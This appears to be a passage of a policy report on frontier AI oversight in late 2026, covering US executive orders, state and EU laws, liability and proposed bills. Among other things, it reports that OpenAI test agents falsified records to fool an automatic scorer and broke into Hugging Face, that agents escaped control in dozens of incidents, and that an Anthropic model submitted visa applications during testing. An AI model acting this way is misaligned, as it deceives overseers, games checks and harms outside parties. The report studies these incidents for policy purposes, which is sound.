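The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the process. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no waiting time before public release. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

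Only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A system that surpassed every virologist but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify, however dangerous its knowledge of viruses. The tests measure what a model can do, and the order does not require any evidence on whether it stays within its instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards AI security.

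The order does little to regulate internal use. Officials may learn of a model early, because a developer can consult the government while the model is still in development, but the order does not limit what the company does with it before release. A review before release would also not have covered the OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers may decline to take part, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to reveal the danger. A short review is the most serious of these gaps for a system that surpasses its examiners. Thirty days is enough to run a fixed set of tests, but experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack on it.

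Before the order, the US standards agency NIST had agreements that gave it access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the results.

### A secret testing framework

The administration finished the framework for these tests by its August 1 deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework is meant to measure a model's offensive abilities before its wider release. The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it.

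In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House to ask it to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models had generally been left out of the conversations. The coalition argued that secrecy helps the largest companies because they know what the government will look for, while others have to guess.

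The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the redacted pages. The group's lawyer said that secret criteria known only to powerful people invite corruption and hide ordinary mistakes.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because publishing them would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and let developers train their models on the answers. That does not justify hiding everything else. The government could publish who decides, which kinds of ability count, how a developer can appeal, and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

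The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related objection to the order itself. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The order also gives no criteria for choosing a "trusted partner", though partners gain early access to the most capable models. An agency that keeps its test and reasoning secret could mistakenly clear a dangerous model or delay a harmless one without anyone outside finding out.

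### Is the review really voluntary?

Accounts differ widely on how much control the government has over releases. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that Trump's AI order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that Trump is in fact regulating AI, through a secret framework for deciding which models companies can release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary but with "mandatory implications".

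Tech Times is right about the law. Under Section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can ignore the review without violating the order, and the government cannot refuse a release for that reason alone.

However, section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, including export control. The Fable 5 directive came ten days after the order, before the testing framework existed, and concerned the same ability the framework was going to measure. The administration therefore had no general power to approve releases, but it did have a power strong enough to take a model away from every customer once the developer found no other practical way to comply.

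If officials can cut off a product days after launch, it is safer for a developer to hear their objections beforehand. TechTarget also doubted whether the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to. A company can legally refuse the US government's request for early access, but that may be unwise if the government is a customer.

This still falls short of approval before release, because a developer can launch unless the government intervenes, rather than having to wait for permission. An export directive must also concern foreign access, so it would be an awkward tool against a model whose main danger came from Americans or from the model's own behaviour. It is similarly awkward for controlling internal use. The Fable 5 directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model but left their American colleagues free to use it for anything.

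EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic supported a legal process for the government to block unsafe releases, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The present arrangement is weak on all those counts. The government may do too little, because developers don't have to show it their models, or too much, because a developer can lose a product without seeing the evidence.

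### The September accord and the auditors

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns frontier models in general, including those already on sale. Its name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

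*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The monitoring covers biological and chemical dangers and hacking, both during training and after release. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

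That scope is much better than the June order's. It would cover a virology model that could not hack, and an internal model that nobody planned to release. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

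At the time of the signing, Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson among its leaders.

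A new incident prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

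The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies and the task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

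These pledges remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding. The deadlines also limit what the first audits can show, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must finish the standards the auditor would apply. Audits have no completion deadline, so a developer could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then release a new model on January 2.

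The auditor's independence is another weak point. Companies choose and pay their AI auditors, as they do their financial auditors. But financial auditors need licences and answer to a regulator that can punish them for careless work, and the accord has no such requirements for AI auditors. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord doesn't require the company to delay a release until the fault is fixed.

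The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly claimed to have working controls but did not could face action, even though it never had to promise anything. That would punish a false statement after the fact, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release by a company that had been honest about the danger.

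### California and New York

California has gone further than Congress in turning company practice into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about certain serious incidents within 15 days.

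*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their evidence, so that public bodies can check their claims and legislators can base later laws on better information.

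SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before a release, and it gives the state no power to block one. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, mainly when a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, or fails to follow its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. A company could also write a weak framework and comply with it.

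The law is unusual in covering internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must regularly send a summary of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. State officials would therefore have some information about a model like OpenAI's research model, but only in summary form.

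Incident reporting is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control or by stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if the agents' false records, aimed mainly at an automatic scorer, amount to that kind of deception. *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its reporting of serious incidents, its supply of capable evaluators, and its preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

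New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office will oversee them. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that rule, so the final law relies on disclosure and penalties. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by California's.

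Federal officials may try to overturn such laws. A December 2025 executive order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) called for a national framework that would forbid conflicting state laws and, in the meantime, a Justice Department task force. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the task force was created in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a developer must obey SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervenes. But it may be reluctant to build expensive procedures around rules that could be overturned.

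### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more power than SB 53 does. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

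The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million.

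A developer does not need a licence to launch a frontier model in Europe. It decides for itself whether it has met its duties, and the European Commission must find a reason to intervene. If the Commission learns of a danger early, it can act before much harm occurs, but it may not see every model before its release.

Internal use is the larger gap. The Act's duties centre on models that a developer places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. It can cover some internal use if that use is essential to a service for people in Europe or affects their rights. It would normally not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory, even if the model's agents could reach a European company's computers. The Act does cover openly published models with systemic risk, but the power to recall them has little effect once others have made copies.

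### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute has tested some models before their release and probably has more practical experience of doing so than any other public body. But it needs developers' agreement to get access, and it cannot block a release or demand to see a model that a company uses internally. Its influence depends on what it finds and whether the developer acts on it.

That access also depends on decisions in Washington. The June order lets the US government see a covered model before "other trusted partners", but doesn't specify whether a foreign testing body could see it at the same time. The Fable 5 directive applied to every foreign national so, read literally, it would have shut out British government testers along with the foreign customers it was aimed at. A country that relies on voluntary access to American models can therefore lose it because of a dispute that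 doesn't involve that country.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its system with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch. Officials can also order corrections to a service or suspend it.

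This review was designed mainly to control what chatbots tell people. The official testing standard lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. A system could do well on such a test and still be excellent at designing a virus or escaping from a sandbox. The 2023 rules also exclude organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most internal use and are poorly suited to open weights that someone in another country downloads and runs.

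No government on this list has both a reliable right to see a frontier model before release and a test suited to knowledge beyond what human experts know. The table lists the powers in force in December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect within weeks.

| Who | Can test before release? | Can block or withdraw? | Who must tell them what? | Internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, with full access | Yes, except for published weights | Staff report under the company's own rules | Yes |
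| US federal government | If the developer agrees | No general power; export controls can cut off foreign nationals | Developers have no general legal duty to report; the SI Force has told them to report incidents | Only indirectly |
| California | No | No; can seek penalties | Large developers send risk summaries; developers report serious incidents | Yes, through disclosure |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No; can seek penalties | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Partly, through disclosure |
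| European Commission | Can evaluate models to enforce the Act, but no routine test before launch | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developers give notice of the largest models and report serious incidents | Mostly no |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | Nobody has a general duty | If the developer agrees |
| Chinese authorities | Yes, for many public services | Yes, for services in mainland China | Companies file before launch | Mostly no |

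## What is the case for releasing under existing rules?

No government can reliably inspect a frontier model before its release. Opponents of new rules argue that the courts already punish careless developers and that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. They also say that delay would lead to avoidable deaths, that society has time to adapt, and that withholding a powerful system leaves too much power with whoever holds it.

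### Courts and consumer law

A developer can face a lawsuit even if no law deals specifically with AI. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, explains that American companies owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a system may have to pay if the system injures people or damages property. The duty can therefore apply to internal use as well as to release.

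California tested the reach of its existing laws on November 16, 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is relying on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI told his office about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, including incidents it later contained. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). The lawsuit covers the research model behind most of the attack, which a duty to test models before release would not cover.

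Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled.

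Federal officials are using consumer law too. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. So many lawsuits give a company a strong reason to be careful, without Congress having to pass a new law.

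But lawsuits are slow, and they depend on evidence that the developer holds. Bonta sued four months after the attack. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wants a new rule that would make developers pay for certain harms even if they weren't careless.

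Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, since whatever it finds may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls after-the-fact liability "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay all the damages it owes. Another Lawfare article points out that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that an AI attack on infrastructure could do more.

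Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would do damage H and the company has assets A, the precaution is worth buying

for society, if c < Δp × H

for the company, if c < Δp × min(H, A)

If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damage would be $10 trillion. Suppose the company responsible could pay only $1 trillion, which is close to what Scientific American reported as investors' valuation of Anthropic. A $5 billion precaution that lowered the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm but save the company an average of only $1 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would not buy it.

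Lawyers have proposed several remedies. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* recommends punitive damages, which a court adds to the victims' compensation. After a small accident, a court could use them to charge the company for the much larger disaster it had risked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines compulsory insurance, which would make a company pay each year for the risk of a disaster. A government would have to require this insurance because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) doubts that ordinary insurers could cover the most extreme risks and proposes bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe occurs.

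Courts could start awarding punitive damages for near-disasters under existing law, but compulsory insurance would need new legislation. None of these remedies would deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Executives have a personal reason to avoid that outcome, but only if they believe it could happen.

### Would new rules protect the largest companies?

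Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, made this charge on September 12, 2026, after the leaders of the biggest AI laboratories called for slower development. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

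Regulation can help large companies even if nobody intends it to. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 million spends half. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) argues that high compliance costs and vague safety standards could concentrate power further. He wants governments to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and to give new laws expiry dates so that legislators have to check whether the laws worked.

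The companies' motives are open to question. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. However, Berkowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed his own company's share sale, saying it had too much safety work to do. Whatever the companies' motives, their support for a rule doesn't make it a bad one.

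California's SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from its main requirements to protect small companies. Frazier reports that startups say they still face extra costs. The exemption also creates a safety problem, because a company can build a dangerous system before it has much revenue. Ineffable Intelligence, for example, is trying to build a superintelligence with money from investors, not customers. An exemption based on what a system can do would protect most small companies without excusing the few that build the most dangerous systems.

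The best evidence of favouritism so far is that the White House showed the secret federal testing framework mainly to large companies, as Stan reported. That happened under a voluntary scheme, so avoiding new laws doesn't prevent regulatory capture. The charge of capture is a good reason to let small companies help write the rules, but it doesn't show that a release needs no outside check.

Frazier's demand for proven risks is reasonable for most products, because people can correct a mistake after seeing some harm. It would be a poor rule for a strict loss of control, because the first proof could be an irreversible disaster.

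### What does waiting cost?

Delaying release deprives people of whatever benefits the system would have brought in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since about 170,000 people die every day.

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

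(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Waiting is better than launching now if safety research lowers the risk fast enough. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

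t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. For example, if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105, and waiting is worthwhile only if today's risk exceeds about 19 percent. Someone who estimates the risk at 15 percent should launch immediately, while someone who estimates it at 50 percent should wait more than nine years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

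| Yearly cut in risk from research | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The advice in the top row is to launch despite a high risk because, if research never lowers that risk, waiting only means that more people die before the launch. The answers also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the advice for a 50 percent risk with no safety progress changes from "launch now" to "never".

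Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are already alive. He notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if we also count the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the people who would gain most from a launch.

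The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the risk. Two careful people can enter risk estimates of 15 and 50 percent into Bostrom's formula and reach opposite conclusions, and no current test could show which estimate is right.

Even if Bostrom's assumptions are correct, they don't support a launch without checks. When he assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. When he adds safety tests, people launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. He assumes that a very dangerous system would usually fail, which Selsam doubts. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries, replace real precautions with paperwork or become permanent, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

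Delay does much less harm with today's models, which can't cure ageing. Bostrom expects systems just short of general human ability to have little effect on death rates at first, because new treatments need long trials. A developer can also work with hospitals and laboratories before releasing a model publicly, as Anthropic did with its search for software flaws. Ordinary users would still miss some benefits during a month's review, and many more during a year's.

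Delay could also let China catch up, as Sacks and others argued in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this argument. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over China's, and that slowing further would create a serious risk to national security. But a review before public release need not slow development, because the company can work on its next model during the review. The argument is stronger against limits on internal use, which would slow research.

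### Slow change and resilience

A new AI ability takes time to change society after a company releases it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call "normal" technologies. They and Rishi Bommasani updated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly because people and organisations take time to change.

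Their title refers to a chart that sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to fit AI into existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing more testing in computer simulations.

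They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its abilities on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If this gap lasts, a system could surpass every mathematician and still depend on people to run a company or a laboratory.

On this view, slow adoption favours release because it gives people time to notice and correct faults before a system is in general use. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a society that relies on restricting access to them will be badly prepared. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

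However, it would be wrong to quote them in defence of the rules of December 2026. They value institutions as a source of stability but write that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They also criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

Slow institutions are also less reassuring when harm can happen quickly. Criminals can adopt a new system without the approval a hospital would need. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, while the maintainers of open-source software may need years to fix the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience is a good answer to this problem, but people have to build that resilience before relying on it to make a release safe.

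### Who holds the power if nobody else has access?

A developer that withholds its best system from the public but keeps using it gives itself, and any government it chooses to help, abilities that nobody else has. For nine weeks in 2026, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use a model that had found flaws in every major operating system. A dishonest company could have used such a model to spy on its rivals. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exception for national security could move AI development into the military, where the public would see less of it and where AI could help somebody seize power.

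Wider access lets more people find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It also lets independent researchers test the developer's claims, so the public doesn't have to rely solely on the developer and a government agency. Carro and colleagues could study how well debate helps human judges because they had access to a capable model.

But when a released model runs on the developer's own computers, other people can use it while the developer still controls it, and the developer may keep a stronger model for itself. Only open weights give other people lasting control, because nobody can take them back.

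Wider access also gives the system to people who want to do harm. If a billion people use it and one in a million wants to kill on a large scale, 1,000 such people will have it. In computer security, the same search for flaws that helps an attacker can help a defender fix them first. Defense takes longer in biology, where people can't protect a population from a new virus as quickly as they can update a browser. The case for wide access is therefore strong only where defenders can act on new knowledge quickly.

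### Which arguments hold for a system beyond human level in general?

The case for release is good for most of today's hosted models when they are used for ordinary work behind the developer's safeguards. A company could pay for most of the harm these models are likely to do, victims will still be alive to sue, and the developer can correct or withdraw the model. The case is much weaker if a model surpasses every expert in virology or in breaking into computers, and weaker still if the developer publishes its weights.

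Liability would fail as the main safeguard for a system that surpassed people in general, because it could do more damage than any company could pay for and might leave no working court to hear the case.

The argument from *slow change* would also be much weaker, because it depends on AI needing people for open-ended work. A system that was better than people at running organisations could remove some of the obstacles that now slow change, though drugs would still take time to work and factories would still take time to build. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has shown that such a system is near, but that reply would no longer apply if a developer were deciding whether to release one.

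*Delay* would do much more harm, because a system that could cure most diseases would do far more good than today's models. This argument holds at any level of ability, but it supports release only if the risk is low enough, and the risk of a beyond-human system is harder to measure. The argument about *China* would also hold, but only for as long as the American lead lasts, and winning the race would be worth little if the winner could not control its system.

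*Regulatory capture* would matter more with a superintelligence, because permission to use one could be worth more than any licence a government has ever granted. The *concentration of power* would also matter more, because a company that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to overrule its own government. That is a strong reason not to leave such a system under one company's control, but releasing it to everyone would not make it easier to control.

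## What new oversight is proposed, and would it be enough?

Most people who want new oversight agree that somebody outside the company should test a powerful model before its release. They disagree about what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. Inconclusive tests are likely to be normal for an AI that surpasses human knowledge, so a law's effect may depend less on who runs the tests than on who bears the burden of proof.

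### Industry standards and aviation-style testing

The least restrictive proposal is for the industry to oversee itself. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has called for an industry standards body for AI. American nuclear companies created a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced engineers to inspect its members' plants, and a company that does badly has to answer to its peers, who know that another accident would hurt them all. AI developers have the same reason to care about one another's mistakes, and their engineers understand the models better than officials do. But the nuclear institute works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. Without a regulator behind it, an AI standards body could do little about a member that ignored its advice or a company that never joined.

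Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require tests of frontier models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compares these models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

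Amodei had previously asked legislators mainly for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, because he worried that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability convinced him that it was time for binding rules. He thinks stricter rules may be necessary, perhaps soon, once the strongest systems resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he doesn't think legislators should adopt them before they are needed.

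That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if present trends continue for a year or two. If he is right about both, Congress would have to start writing the stricter law before anyone could see that it was necessary. He does want governments to prepare to respond faster, but such preparation is much weaker than a law already in force.

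In September, Amodei also argued for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but only as far as the American lead over China allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that a second part of the essay lists five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October is narrower than the June essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, is not on that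 list. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the evaluators would not need a licence and that officials would have to prove the imminent danger in court. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

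Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That depends on whether the new procedure would replace existing powers such as export controls. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has a decent reason to want a court involved. But a court can demand evidence from officials without requiring them to show that disaster is imminent.

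### The bills before Congress

Three bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE, would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *FRONTIER*, the oldest of these proposals, on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. It took the core of a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes two outside checks. A licensed private organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. An auditor would then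 certify that the company was following it. California's law has no equivalent of the first check. The foundation likes that FRONTIER leaves technical standards out of the law, where they would soon be out of date.

The bill's definition of a reportable incident has a gap. The summary in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) counts deception by a model only if it happens "outside a designed evaluation". The OpenAI agents were being evaluated when they falsified records and broke into Hugging Face. Their attack might still count as a loss of control, which the summary lists separately. But OpenAI had admitted responsibility two days before the bill was introduced, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and whether such an incident must be reported should not depend on a generous reading of the definition.

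Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced *MONITOR* on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private organisations doing the verification. The idea has some bipartisan history. In 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying an advanced system until they met the requirements of an Energy Department evaluation programme, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported.

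Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of *SAFE* on December 2, according to another release carried by Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's test.

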